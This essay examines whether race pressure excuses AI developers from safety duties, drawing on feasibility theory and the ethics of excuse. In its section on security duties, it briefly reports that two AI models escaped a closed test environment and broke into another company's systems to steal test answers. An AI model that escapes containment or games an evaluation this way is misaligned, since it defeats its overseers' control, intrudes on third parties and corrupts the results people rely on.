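# Does competitive pressure excuse AI developers from safety duties?

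## The excuse and the duties it is meant to lift

The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models ("developers") compete for customers, investors, staff and influence. Many people at these companies accept that longer testing, tighter security or a slower pace would make the technology safer, but say that a company that did this alone would fall too far behind its rivals. Whether this excuses a developer is partly a question about markets but mostly one of moral philosophy, because it depends on what the developer owed other people and what kind of reason can release it from that duty.

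The reply has become common. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the text, in which the signers describe each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* states more bluntly that no single lab "can afford to pull the brake alone". The signers were asking for help, not defending a particular release, but a company can use the same words to defend one. An invented case makes it easier to see what that defense would have to establish.

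Alder, an AI developer, has finished a new model. In a few trials, the model gave working instructions for breaking into hospital computer networks, though Alder had trained it to refuse such requests. Alder's staff cannot tell whether this was a quirk of those trials or a weakness that any determined user could exploit. Three months of testing would answer the question, but Birch, Alder's closest rival, will release a comparable model in two weeks. Alder releases its model now. When a journalist asks why it did not test first, the chief executive answers that the company could not delay with Birch about to release.

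### What Alder owes

The most general safety duty is not to expose outsiders to unjustified risk. Smith (2024) notes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers hold that people have a right not to be put at risk of harm by others, in addition to their right not to be harmed by them. On that view, Alder may wrong the hospitals even if, by luck, no attack ever comes. The duty is limited to unjustified risk because nearly everything people do, including driving to work, puts somebody at some risk, and a duty to impose none would forbid almost everything.

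More specific duties follow, including a duty to test. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek holds that people have a moral duty to take reasonable care in investigating the relevant facts before they act. If he is right, Alder cannot defend itself by saying it did not know the fault was serious, because it had a duty to find out.

Another duty is to secure the model, both by protecting it from theft and by keeping it inside its test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to their test (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.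 Developers also have a duty to disclose what they know, because outsiders like Hugging Face can defend themselves better if they learn it early. The last duty is to hold back, which means delaying or withholding a model when nothing else reduces the risk to a level the developer can justify. Alder's test takes three months, so its duty to test is also a duty to hold back until the results are in.

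These moral duties bind developers even if no statute requires them. Legislators themselves seem to agree. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers who describe themselves as the leads behind the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety call on the developers to work together to eliminate the risk of a catastrophe. They evidently did not think complying with their own laws was enough. Courts, too, sometimes require more care than is customary in a trade. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes a 1932 American case in which a tugboat fell short of its duty of care because it had no working radio receiver, although tugs commonly carried none.

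Moral duties also matter most where other pressures toward safety are weak. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. The hospitals in the example are not Alder's customers, so they cannot punish it by buying from Birch.

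Expert opinion also suggests that developers have safety duties. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts assigned the highest responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors such as governments and standards bodies. They judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. For weapons and cyberattacks, *Unmitigated?* (2026) lists a mean responsibility rating of 4.8 for general-purpose developers, labeled "primary". It also finds that only 62% of the general-purpose developers among the 100 largest companies acknowledge that risk. A panel's opinion cannot prove that a duty exists, but it does suggest that a developer who denies having any such duty owes a substantial explanation.

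### Why each firm does better by being fast

The pressure Alder's chief executive describes is real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first. A small table shows the structure of this pressure. Each firm chooses to be careful (it tests for three months) or fast (it releases at once). The invented numbers represent how well each firm does by its own standards.

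| | Birch is careful | Birch is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Alder is careful | Alder 3, Birch 3 | Alder 0, Birch 4 |
| Alder is fast | Alder 4, Birch 0 | Alder 1, Birch 1 |

If Birch is careful, Alder gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If Birch is fast, Alder gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. So Alder does better by being fast whatever Birch does, and since the table is symmetrical, the same holds for Birch. Both go fast and get 1 each, though they would each have got 3 if both had been careful.

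This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that the reasoning needs only the order of the payoffs. Each developer does best by going fast alone, next best if both are careful, worse if both go fast, and worst by being careful alone. Alder needs to know only its own payoffs, not what Birch is thinking. Once both are going fast, neither can improve its position by changing course alone, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

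With these numbers, Alder loses 1 point by taking care and Birch gains 3, whatever Birch does. Each firm is in effect refusing a small loss that would bring the other a much larger gain, which is why both would benefit from an agreement.

The table records what the two firms gain and lose, but not the effects on the hospitals. A race could therefore suit both firms and still be wrong because of what it does to everyone else. For the same reason, the table cannot excuse anybody by itself. It shows why a firm that looks only to its own interest will skip the test, but that doesn't justify skipping it, just as the money gained from embezzlement can explain the crime without justifying it.

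### Four answers to a charge of wrongdoing

Some critics accuse the industry of wrongdoing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026) that researchers and employees involved in scaling AI "are doing something wrong". Someone accused of wrongdoing can answer that they had no duty, that another duty outweighed it, that the act was justified, or that they have an excuse. "We could not afford to" is vague enough to mean any of these.

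The most complete answer is that there was no duty to breach. Philosophers often reach it through the principle that "ought implies can", which means that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, argues that an agent has an obligation at a given time only if the agent then has the ability and the opportunity to fulfil it. Ability means the necessary skills, physical capacities and knowledge, and opportunity means a situation that lets the agent use them. He reasons that an obligation to do something brings a reason to do it, that a reason for action must concern something the agent could potentially do, and that what an agent could potentially do is whatever the agent has the ability and opportunity to do. He concedes that the second claim may be more controversial than the principle itself.

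On his broad definition of "can", people can do a thing even when they cannot bring themselves to do it, or when nobody could reasonably expect it of them, for instance because they would die. The prospect of ruin may well matter morally, but it does not make an act impossible.

Critics of the principle cite a student who goes to the cinema instead of writing a paper due at nine the next morning. At three minutes to nine, she can no longer hand it in on time. If that ends her duty, it seems people can escape duties by making themselves unable to fulfil them. Vranas replies that the duty does lapse once she cannot fulfil it, but that new duties she can fulfil typically replace it. The lapse does not excuse her conduct the evening before, when she had the duty and could have fulfilled it. Alder's case depends on whether its obstacles are hard constraints, such as the laws of physics, or soft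 ones, such as prices and customs, which people can change.

An agent who admits the duty may still say that a stronger duty outweighed it. The British philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971) held that there are several basic duties, among them keeping promises, doing good and not harming others, and that each counts for or against an act without settling the matter alone. Ross called them prima facie duties; many philosophers now say pro tanto, "to that extent". Suppose that Alder's model could also stop an attack already under way on the same hospitals. Its duty to help them now might then outweigh its duty to test first. The duty to test would remain a real consideration even after losing, so Alder would have reason to do the next best thing, such as warning the hospitals about the fault. Ross did not give all duties equal weight, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David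 Ross* (2010) sets out. He thought the duty not to harm more pressing than the duty to do good, except where the good very substantially outweighs the harm. Alder could not simply set the general benefits of an early release against the danger to the hospitals and call it even. (Ross wrote of harm and not of risk, and a slight risk presumably weighs less than a certain injury.)

Justification is broader than outweighing. Austin (1956), in *A Plea for Excuses*, describes it as admitting the act and arguing that it was good, sensible or at least permissible in the circumstances. A release can be permissible even if no competing duty requires it. For example, the hospitals might have agreed to bear the risk in return for early access, or the loss to Alder might have been more than anyone is morally required to bear.

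Someone who offers an excuse concedes that the act was bad but disputes how far they are responsible for it. Austin imagines someone who drops a tea-tray. They offer a justification if they say "an emotional storm was about to break out", and an excuse if they say "there was a wasp". Alder would have an excuse if an outside laboratory had forged a clean test report. Kelly's *What Is an Excuse?* treats excuses as considerations of fairness that limit how far blame is an appropriate response to wrongdoing. Austin remarks that few excuses get anyone off completely, and that the average one brings only partial relief.

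A justification permits Alder to do the same again in the same circumstances, but an excuse does not, because an excused act is still wrong and would be wrong the next time. A chief executive who announces before the release that the company will skip the test because of Birch is therefore asking for permission, which an excuse cannot give.

Philosophers disagree about where excuse ends and justification begins, including in cases close to competitive pressure. On the classical view, someone with a full excuse did wrong but was not at fault. Bruno, in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, argues that three standard excuses, ignorance, duress and compulsion, can bear directly on whether the act was permissible at all. *Excuse, justification and collapse* raises the broader worry that any excuse could be recast as a justification, and finds little prospect of preventing this within morality,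 at least under the limits the paper sets itself. Pressure from a rival is somewhat like duress, so it is a fair question whether severe pressure changes what a developer may do or only how harshly others should judge the developer. Permissibility and blame are still separate questions, even if one consideration sometimes settles both.

### Five claims inside "we cannot afford to"

At least five claims can stand behind Alder's answer, and they call for different evidence.

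"We are unable" would mean that Alder lacks the staff, machines or time to run the test. If that is true, and ought implies can, Alder had no duty to run it. But this defence excuses a developer only from what it is unable to do. In a comment that thezvi quotes, an OpenAI employee praised the petition for asking the government to take on a task that no lab can do alone. That task is coordinating the pace of the whole frontier, which is different from testing one model.

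If Alder says "It costs too much", it concedes that it can run the test but objects to what it would lose by doing so. Axios describes the stakes for a lab that slows alone as "commercial, strategic and technological defeat". The strength of the excuse depends on how large the loss is and who bears it. A large enough loss may justify skipping the test, since morality plausibly lets people decline some sacrifices, but a smaller one might at most reduce Alder's blame.

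"The others do not do it" can mean two things. Alder may mean that common practice shows what reasonable care requires, in which case it has already met its duty. Or it may mean that it is unfair for Alder to bear a burden that Birch ignores, in which case Alder has less of a duty or deserves less blame for failing to meet it. Leo Gao, another signer from OpenAI, observes that no one is willing to stop alone, but concludes that developers must coordinate, not that they are free to carry on.

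The replacement argument ("someone worse would replace us") is that a careful developer should keep pace because a less careful one would otherwise take the lead. Nolan reports the concern that a company slowing down alone would cede ground to less cautious rivals, and the safety policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, contains a version of the argument. If the argument is true of Alder, it would establish more than any of the other claims. Three months of testing would leave the hospitals no safer, or even less safe, so concern for the hospitals would be a reason to release now. Alder would then be justified in racing, and perhaps have a duty to.

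"It is not our role" leaves the decision to someone else. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, also a signer, strongly agrees with its position that democratic processes, not individual labs, should decide the pace of progress. If that also holds for Alder, there is still a duty to slow development, but it belongs to legislators and regulators, and Alder's part is to inform them and comply.

Saeri and colleagues divide responsibility for a risk into who can address it, who should address it, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen. A developer that pleads inability denies that it can address the risk. One that says the risk is not its job denies that it should, and one that says a worse developer would take its place denies that its own restraint would prevent the harm. A developer that complains about cost or its rivals' conduct disputes only how much the responsibility requires of it.

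Developers tend to make these claims together, yet some are hard to reconcile with others. A company that warns about who would replace it if it stopped is conceding that it could stop. Similarly, complaining about the price of a test concedes that the company could run one.

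## Hard and soft constraints on what can be done

People often say "cannot" both when something is impossible and when it is too expensive. An engineer says that a signal cannot outrun light, and Alder's chief executive says that the company cannot delay when Birch is about to release. Political philosophers have studied the difference because critics call so many ambitious proposals, from open borders to nuclear disarmament, infeasible.

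### Two tests of feasibility

Much of the recent debate goes back to Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's account in *Political Feasibility*. Roughly, they hold that an outcome is feasible if a particular agent could actually bring it about in particular circumstances. Whether a three-month safety test is feasible therefore depends on who would run it and when. It may be easy for Alder but impossible for a two-person start-up, and impossible even for Alder if the results are due by Friday.

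The account contains two tests, and the binary one rules outcomes out. According to the wording Hamlin (2017) reproduces in *Feasibility Four Ways*, it is feasible for an agent to bring about an outcome by some action only if doing so "is not incompatible with any hard constraint". Hard constraints are limits that nobody can overcome, such as the laws of logic and of nature. This is stated only as a necessary condition, so passing the test does not prove an outcome feasible. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, gives a full definition. An outcome O is feasible in the binary sense if and only if some agent has an available action A such that the probability of O given A is above zero, or P(O | A) > 0.

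The scalar test ranks outcomes by how feasible they are under soft constraints, which are economic, institutional and cultural obstacles that make success less likely but not impossible. One outcome is more feasible than another if, given these constraints, the agent would be more likely to achieve it if they tried. Lawford-Smith sets an outcome's scalar feasibility equal to its probability given the agent's best available action, because a feeble attempt shows little about what the agent can do. Similarly, to judge how easily a window breaks, one should consider throwing a brick at it rather than staring at it.

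Suppose Alder wants to know within three months whether any determined user could exploit the fault in its model. Outside specialists would have an 80% chance of settling the question, Alder's own staff 60%, and a search through old records 10% (the figures are invented). The scalar feasibility of getting an answer is 0.8. If Birch hires all the specialists, that feasibility falls to 0.6. Alder is then less likely to get an answer, but it can still run the test.

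These probabilities are conditional on an attempt. Otherwise a company could make a test infeasible merely by resolving never to run it. (Whether unwillingness can ever amount to inability is a separate dispute.)

### Where an attempt can fail

Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, points out that an agent usually brings something about in three steps: deciding to act, carrying out the action, and achieving the result. An agent can fail at any of them. Workers who want a raise must first resolve to strike, then keep the strike going, then extract a concession from the managers. One worker may find it hard to join because she is tempted to leave the striking to others, while another joins readily but bargains badly. Gilabert also imagines a man whose phobia prevents him from deciding to go near a dangerous spider, although he could otherwise easily brush it away from his helpless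 friend. It would be misleading to call the rescue feasible for him just because he is physically able to move his arm.

At Alder, the directors must decide to delay, the staff must keep testing for three months while Birch signs up customers, and the test must reveal whether the weakness is general. Investors can influence the decision by threatening to replace the directors. Rivals can disrupt the testing by hiring away Alder's testers halfway through. If nobody has a reliable method for finding such weaknesses, the test may not produce a result even if Alder does everything it planned. A company that says "we can't" should be able to say which of these steps would fail. Birch's release date mostly makes the decision unpleasant, and has little effect on whether Alder's staff could do the work or whether the work would give an answer.

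### What a constraint does to a duty

A hard constraint cancels a duty, because ought implies can, while a soft constraint leaves the duty in place but may weaken it. Under a soft constraint, the agent has to weigh the lower chance of success along with everything else. Gilabert wants to avoid both chasing desirable outcomes that have almost no chance of being achieved and giving in to a bad state of affairs by treating as fixed what people could change.

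In his example, strikers can demand a 20% raise, with a very low chance of success, or a 10% raise, with a very high one. If they are desperately poor, the odds are a reason to settle for the smaller raise. If they are fairly comfortable, the risk of demanding the larger one matters less. Both raises are possible and the larger one is better in itself, but the probabilities still affect what the workers should do.

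However, a low probability of success does not always weaken a duty much. Gilabert imagines a psychopath who credibly threatens to kill a man's son unless the man draws the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck in one try. The man's only relevant options are to pick a card or not, and picking one gives him just under a 2% chance of success. It would be odd to say that he has an obligation to draw the jack of hearts, because he can't control which card he draws. But he surely has an obligation to pick a card.

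The example is convincing partly because the father loses nothing by picking a card and has nothing better to do with the time. If he could use that minute to call the police, with an even chance of a rescue, he should do that instead. Similarly, if a developer's final check takes an afternoon and has a 2% chance of catching a fault that endangers hospitals, "it probably won't find anything" is a poor reason to skip it. But the low probability would be a good reason if the check occupied the whole testing staff for a year, during which other checks would find much more. So there can be a duty to try even when the chance of success is small, but the strength of that duty depends on the stakes and on the time and resources the attempt would take from other work.

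### Sorting the obstacles that developers face

Some obstacles in AI development are logical. Not every developer can be first, if being first means being ahead of all the others. Similarly, in Gilabert's own example, strikers cannot win a wage above the national average for every worker in a country. This limit frustrates the companies' ambitions but not their safety duties, because nobody has a duty to ensure that everyone wins.

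Time sets hard limits as well. A test that follows users for six months cannot finish in a week, whatever a company spends on it. But some six-month tests are long only because they involve a lot of work. If a test takes 26 weeks of computation that can be divided among machines, 26 times as many machines might finish it in about a week, and the obstacle is the price of the machines. A developer that cites a lack of time should say whether the test requires months to pass or just more people and equipment.

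Money is usually a soft constraint, but Lawford-Smith counts the absolute limit of a budget as a hard one. That limit includes whatever the agent could beg, steal or borrow. A start-up that could not raise the cost of a test by any means is unable to run it, but a large developer that would have to take the money from its marketing budget is able to, even if the marketing matters a great deal to it.

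Security is harder to classify. Suppose nobody yet knows how to protect a model from theft by the best-equipped state intelligence services. An order to make Alder's model safe from them by next month would conflict with a hard constraint, because no amount of effort would achieve it. But the laws of physics may not rule out such protection, and engineers may have developed it in ten years. Lawford-Smith therefore distinguishes timeless hard constraints from time-sensitive ones. A person who speaks only one language cannot hold a conversation in another today, but can enroll in a class. Hamlin similarly distinguishes what is feasible absolutely from what is feasible relative to the knowledge of a given time. Space flight was always feasible in the absolute sense, but not relative to what people knew in the early twentieth century.

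The sorting therefore needs a date. "Security against the strongest states is infeasible" may be true this year and false in 2036. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, attributes a different view of such cases to Wiens's *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier* (2014), that an outcome was feasible from the start if a complicated route leads to it. Silva replies that legalizing same-sex marriage in the United States was not highly feasible in the 1980s by any series of steps, and became so partly because younger generations replaced older ones. Support among Americans rose from 12.6% in 1988 to 54.9% in 2014. Silva's example does not quite meet the objection, because it concerns degrees of feasibility and Wiens was writing about the binary kind. Putting the date into the outcome does meet it, because "secure by next month" is infeasible and will stay so, while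 "secure by 2036" may already be feasible. Only the claim about next month helps a developer explain why its model is insecure then.

Even then, inability excuses less than it seems to. If Alder cannot protect a dangerous model from theft, its duty to protect that model lapses, but it can still refrain from building the model, which requires no unknown technology. Partial protection, such as security that stops criminals but not states, is also worth having. In *The Concept of Feasibility*, the philosopher Daniel Guillery notes that people may have to work toward an outcome they cannot reach if getting closer to it is itself desirable and feasible. Ignorance can also be a reason to do research, as Hamlin observes of a disease for which nobody has found a vaccine.

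Investor demands, export policy and a culture of fast release are examples of the three kinds of soft constraint that Lawford-Smith thinks most obvious: economic, institutional and cultural. Investors can accept later returns or be replaced by more patient ones. Export rules may block foreign sales that would have paid for longer testing, but officials wrote those rules and can amend them. Engineers who are used to releasing a model as soon as it works can get used to waiting. A constraint can be soft even if changing it is slow and difficult, and even if the change doesn't happen within the lifetimes of the people working for it.

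One agent's choice can be a constraint on another. Lawford-Smith counts other people's motivation among the soft constraints on an agent, but not the agent's own. In her example, Kim Jong-un could easily lift the restrictions on leaving North Korea, but Australia can hardly take in North Koreans while he keeps them. Similarly, Alder has to reckon with Birch's release date, but Birch cannot cite that date as an obstacle, because Birch chose it. Each company can truthfully call the other's haste a constraint, but not its own.

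### Is the distinction sound?

Wiens thinks the line between hard and soft constraints obscures the hard limits on the economic, institutional and cultural resources people can obtain, and so on what they can achieve. His alternative generalizes the production possibility frontier, which in economics is the boundary of the combinations of goods an economy can produce with its inputs and techniques. Wiens counts technology, institutions and motivation as resources alongside money. On his account, a state of affairs is feasible only if people could bring it about with the resources they have, or with resources they could get by investing or converting those. He offers this as a necessary condition, not a complete definition.

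He also appeals to ordinary usage. When the Nigerian president Goodluck Jonathan said it was not feasible to start an African free trade regime in 2017, he meant that conditions on the continent were not right, not that it would break a law of logic or physics. He also seems to have been ruling it out rather than calling it unlikely.

The frontier is useful for thinking about a developer with limited staff. Say Alder has 100 testers. Testing whether its model helps with attacks on hospitals would take 60 of them, and testing whether it helps with biological weapons would take 50. Alder can do either test in the time available, but not both. Considering each test separately would hide this. A critic who shows that Alder could have taken any one of ten precautions has not shown that it could have taken all ten.

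Silva replies that a hard limit on money or staff is a hard constraint, but that this does not make every economic obstacle hard. He argues that the United States has the resources for a fairer and more efficient health system, and that the obstacles are political culture and vested interests, which persuasion and bargaining could overcome. He adds that the resources that matter are those of the agent in question. A senator can help a health bill along just by voting for it, while campaigners need years and a great deal of money. He also thinks it would be bizarre to deny that he can bake a chocolate cake next Sunday just because he could not also make every other dish he likes. In his view, one should first ask whether each thing is feasible alone, and consider combinations when deciding what to do overall.

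Silva's reply preserves the distinction, but Wiens's point about combinations still matters for duties, as Silva largely accepts. A developer may truthfully say that it could not do everything, but it then has to show how it used the staff it had, including those it assigned to releasing the product sooner.

Guillery makes a more radical criticism in an earlier thesis, *The concept of feasibility and its role in moral and political philosophy*, where he calls any division into hard and soft constraints "somewhat arbitrary". Facts vary in how hard they are to change, from people's favorite ice cream to the laws of physics, and no point on that scale separates the feasible from the infeasible. In *The Concept of Feasibility* he argues that someone told that a reform is not feasible can sensibly ask, "holding fixed what?" For a small party that favors participatory democracy, the reform may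 be infeasible if the current electoral system and public opinion are held fixed, but feasible if only the deepest facts of human nature are. The first reading may be the right one when the party decides whether to seek votes in parliament this year, and the second when it decides whether to start persuading the public.

Whether Alder can run a three-month test depends on which facts are held fixed. The test is impossible if these include Birch's release date, the investors' patience and Alder's determination to release no later than Birch. If only Alder's determination is allowed to vary, the test becomes possible, though expensive. Guillery leaves open which facts to hold fixed for which moral question, but one plainly cannot treat Alder's refusal to delay as fixed in order to show that it was unable to delay. Birch's plans can be held fixed, because Alder does not control them and would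 be foolish to ignore them when it decides what to do on Monday.

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith need a sharp line between hard and soft constraints only for borderline cases. A rival's release date is not borderline, because it is much closer to ice cream than to physics on Guillery's scale. This holds even if the scale has no sharp line through its middle, which may well be true.

On another view, feasible means achievable without undue cost. This view would suit developers best, since a ruinous precaution would count as infeasible, not merely expensive. Southwood objects in *The feasibility issue* that whether a proposal is infeasible seems to be a different question from whether it would be extremely costly. People also deliberate about very costly options when the alternatives are worse, which would make little sense if those options were infeasible. Lawford-Smith makes a related point about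 effort, using the example of a husband who could stage his wife's favorite opera to save their marriage. Staging it would take all his time and resources and may be a terrible idea, but he can do it.

### How unlikely is too unlikely?

The binary test is very permissive because it counts any outcome with a probability above zero as feasible. By that test, it seems feasible for someone with no medical training to perform brain surgery, because a random series of hand movements might happen to be the right one. Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood used this kind of case to argue that feasibility requires a reasonable probability of success if the agent tries. On their view, very unlikely outcomes are infeasible even when no law of nature rules them out.

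Silva tries to exclude the lucky surgeon without setting a threshold. He argues that the binary test is about what agents can do intentionally, which often requires the relevant skill, the capacity to use it and the opportunity. An amateur lacks the skill. Guillery similarly requires that the agent be able to succeed through competence rather than luck. He gives the example of a snooker player who makes a difficult shot about one time in eight. It is not feasible for the player to make the shot on the first attempt, but it is feasible to make it within about eight attempts. (If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in eight is about 66%.) Safety tests that often miss can be thought of in the same way. If a method finds a hidden fault one time in eight, a single run gives little reason for confidence, but the low success rate does not excuse a developer from running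 it repeatedly.

Gilabert rejects all fixed thresholds, partly because they discard information that people need. With a threshold of 50%, a plan with a 55% chance of success counts as feasible alongside one with a 95% chance, while a plan with a 45% chance does not. Someone who knew only which plans were feasible could not tell that the 95% plan was far better than the 55% plan, or that the 45% plan was nearly as good as the 55% one. He also argues from the card case, in which someone can still be obliged to try even though the chance of success is less than 2%.

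Gilabert argues against moving the threshold with the stakes, so that a tiny chance is enough when a child's life depends on it. He thinks this confuses how likely an outcome is with how much it matters, and that it is clearer to estimate the probability first and then weigh it explicitly. He does accept that some soft constraints can be treated as fixed for practical purposes. For example, the political philosopher John Rawls designed his principles of justice for societies with only moderate scarcity, and Gilabert accepts that as a working assumption for modern conditions.

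Part of this dispute is about words. A defender of thresholds can agree that the father must pick a card and deny only that he must draw the jack of hearts, a claim Gilabert himself finds awkward to make. The rest is more about blame. *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (Carey 2025) describes a common view on which nobody has a duty to achieve the highly improbable, though they may have a duty to try, and nobody deserves blame for trying and failing. That seems right for a developer that worked hard on security and lost its model to an exceptionally capable thief. It does not excuse a developer that did not try because it expected to fail. Thresholds therefore matter less for developers than they might seem to. Gilabert still has the better case, because most safety decisions are choices between precautions with different chances of working, and a threshold would hide those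 differences.

### What kind of constraint a race is

A race is a soft constraint because it makes slowing down unlikely but not impossible. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, each firm can choose to be careful or fast, and the equilibrium is only a prediction of which it will choose. Carey quotes the philosopher David Estlund's remark that it is pretty easy to dance like a chicken in front of your boss, though you will almost certainly never do it. Similarly, it may be almost certain that no developer will slow down alone, but that is poor evidence that none can.

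A race makes some outcomes less likely, so it matters which outcome a developer is aiming for. Alder will very probably succeed if it tries to test its model for three months before release, but it will probably fail if it also tries to keep level with Birch. Whether both firms test depends on Birch as well, whose motivation is a soft constraint on Alder. Wiens observes that even well-meaning agents may lack the motivation to cooperate when the stakes are high and they have no assurance that others will do the same. That is a serious obstacle to a joint slowdown, but people can create such assurance.

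Southwood describes a mistake that is easy to make here. People judge that a carbon-neutral economy is infeasible when they have shown only that one without higher petrol prices is infeasible. Alder makes the same mistake if it says that it cannot test when it means that it cannot test without falling behind competitors. *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, a later paper by Southwood, argues that the function of calling options feasible or infeasible is to settle which ones are worth deliberating about at all. So if Alder's directors accept that delay is infeasible, they will never compare what the company would lose by delaying with the harm that delay might spare the hospitals.

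Some limits in a race are hard. Alder cannot complete a three-month test in two weeks, and the two firms cannot both come first. So they cannot both test for three months and both keep every chance of an early lead. But Alder's safety duty required only the test, which Alder could have run by releasing later, so the race did not cancel the duty. The likely loss of customers, staff or influence can still count against the duty, and how heavily depends on how large the loss would be.

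## Unable or unwilling: one firm, all firms and their choices

Alder's directors could accept that a three-month test was possible and still say that they would never have finished it. Suppose they expect, with good reason, that six weeks in, with Birch signing up customers, their largest investors would demand a release and they would give in. Alder has the staff and the money for the test and lacks only the directors' resolve. Philosophers disagree about whether a lack of resolve can ever amount to inability.

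### "Can't" and "won't"

Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, discusses people who cannot bring themselves to do what morality seems to require. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that ought implies can. But he holds that a person can do something if and only if she would tend to succeed were she to try and not give up. A man who cares so little about his neighbor that he will never try to help her is therefore still able to help if he would succeed by trying.

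Estlund's main example is Bill, who dumps his garbage by the side of the road because taking it to the dump is more trouble. Bill is deeply selfish, and although he wishes he had more willpower, he cannot bring himself to stop. He has no phobia, compulsion or illness. Estlund thinks it would be silly for Bill to claim that his lack of willpower frees him from the requirement not to litter. Alder's directors are in a similar position. They would finish the test if they tried and did not give up, so by Estlund's definition they can finish it, and their weakness does not cancel the duty.

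The directors could not excuse themselves by adding that any other board would give in too. Estlund imagines a line of people behind Bill, each of whom reports the same selfishness and asks whether it exempts them. If it does not exempt Bill, it does not exempt anyone behind him, even if the line contains every human being. Estlund grants that some requirements are too demanding, but he thinks this must be because what people would give up is worth protecting, not because most people find it hard to give up. Otherwise, cruelty would become permissible if enough people were naturally cruel.

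Gilabert doubts that Bill is unable to will going to the dump. Bill's selfishness makes going hard and unlikely, but this shows only that he won't go. People with phobias are better examples of people who cannot will an act, but Estlund sets phobias aside, allowing that some may cancel a requirement. Gilabert also objects more generally that a person has to will an act to do it intentionally, so if ought implies "can do", it also implies "can will". Wiens challenged the same step in Estlund's argument, and Estlund defended it in *Reply to Wiens* (2015).

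Gilabert's general objection seems right about intentional action, but it does little to help Alder's directors. They would first have to show that they are more like someone with a phobia than like Bill, and two of Southwood's examples make this difficult. He supposes that he is virtually certain never to read the complete works of the novelist Alain Robbe-Grillet, because a reliable friend has told him he would find them insufferably dull. Reading them is still an option, since he could decide to do it. By contrast, Alarice, a world-class pianist, has a pathological aversion to playing "Chopsticks", which she associates with a terrible childhood event. She would play it easily if she tried, but she is incapable of deciding to try, so it is not an option for her.

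Like Southwood's forecast about his reading, the directors' forecast that they will give in does not remove refusing the investors from the options to consider. If the directors do not consider refusing because of the forecast, they help to make the forecast come true.

Southwood also discusses a proposal by the philosopher Zofia Stemplowska for telling such cases apart. In her view, whether people can try to do something depends partly on whether they would try if they were offered a large reward or faced a serious threat. Alarice would presumably refuse even then. If Alder's directors would stand up to the investors when each faced a heavy court fine for ending the test early, they were probably able to do so all along. Estlund similarly describes a doctor who cannot bring himself to work four more hours a week to help a dozen more patients, but would do it for slightly more pay. Southwood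 doubts that Stemplowska's proposal can define feasibility, but it still provides useful evidence about a particular board.

Fear of the investors might lessen the directors' blame even if it does not cancel their duty. Estlund imagines someone who could save lives only by crossing a glass bridge over a canyon, but is too frightened to do it. He thinks the fear mitigates the blame but does not justify the failure. It also mitigates the blame only if the person cared about the lives at stake and fear was what stopped them. Someone who could cross to save a cat but not a person may be held back by something other than fear. Similarly, if Alder's directors had defied the same investors to continue a favorite project, they could hardly say that fear of investors prevented them from protecting hospitals.

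### When a company predicts its own failure

Suppose the directors could finish the test but correctly predict that they won't. It is not obvious whether they should plan around their own weakness when deciding what to do now. *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) discusses this problem using a character called Professor Procrastinate. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job talk. If he agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If he declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If he agrees but writes nothing, the student will get no offer. The professor is able to write the comments, but if he agreed to, he would freely choose not to.

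Actualists think the professor ought to decline, because what he ought to do now depends on what he would actually do later. Possibilists think he ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action he could take.

Alder's directors face a similar choice if they could also spend two weeks blocking the model's most dangerous functions and warning the hospitals before releasing it. This would protect the hospitals less than a finished test, but more than a test that Alder abandons in week six. An actualist would tell the directors to choose the two-week plan, and a possibilist would tell them to start the full test. Neither would tell them to release the model immediately without precautions, which is what Alder did.

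Both views have awkward consequences. Possibilism can require someone to take a step that will lead to the worst result, such as starting a test they will abandon. Actualism seems to excuse people too easily, because the weaker the directors' resolve, the less they owe. If they would give up even on the two-week plan, an actualist might ask them only to send the hospitals a warning. The encyclopedia gives an extreme case of a murderer who will kill ten people later unless he kills one now. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one now, although he could kill nobody.

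Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they avoid part of this difficulty by making the answer depend on which options are compared. The professor ought to decline if the options are just agreeing and declining, but among whole courses of action, he ought to agree and write the comments. They deny that a duty to agree and write the comments implies a duty to agree. Estlund agrees with them on this point of logic but takes no position on actualism. He compares the case to steak sauce, which is good to have with steak but not necessarily without it.

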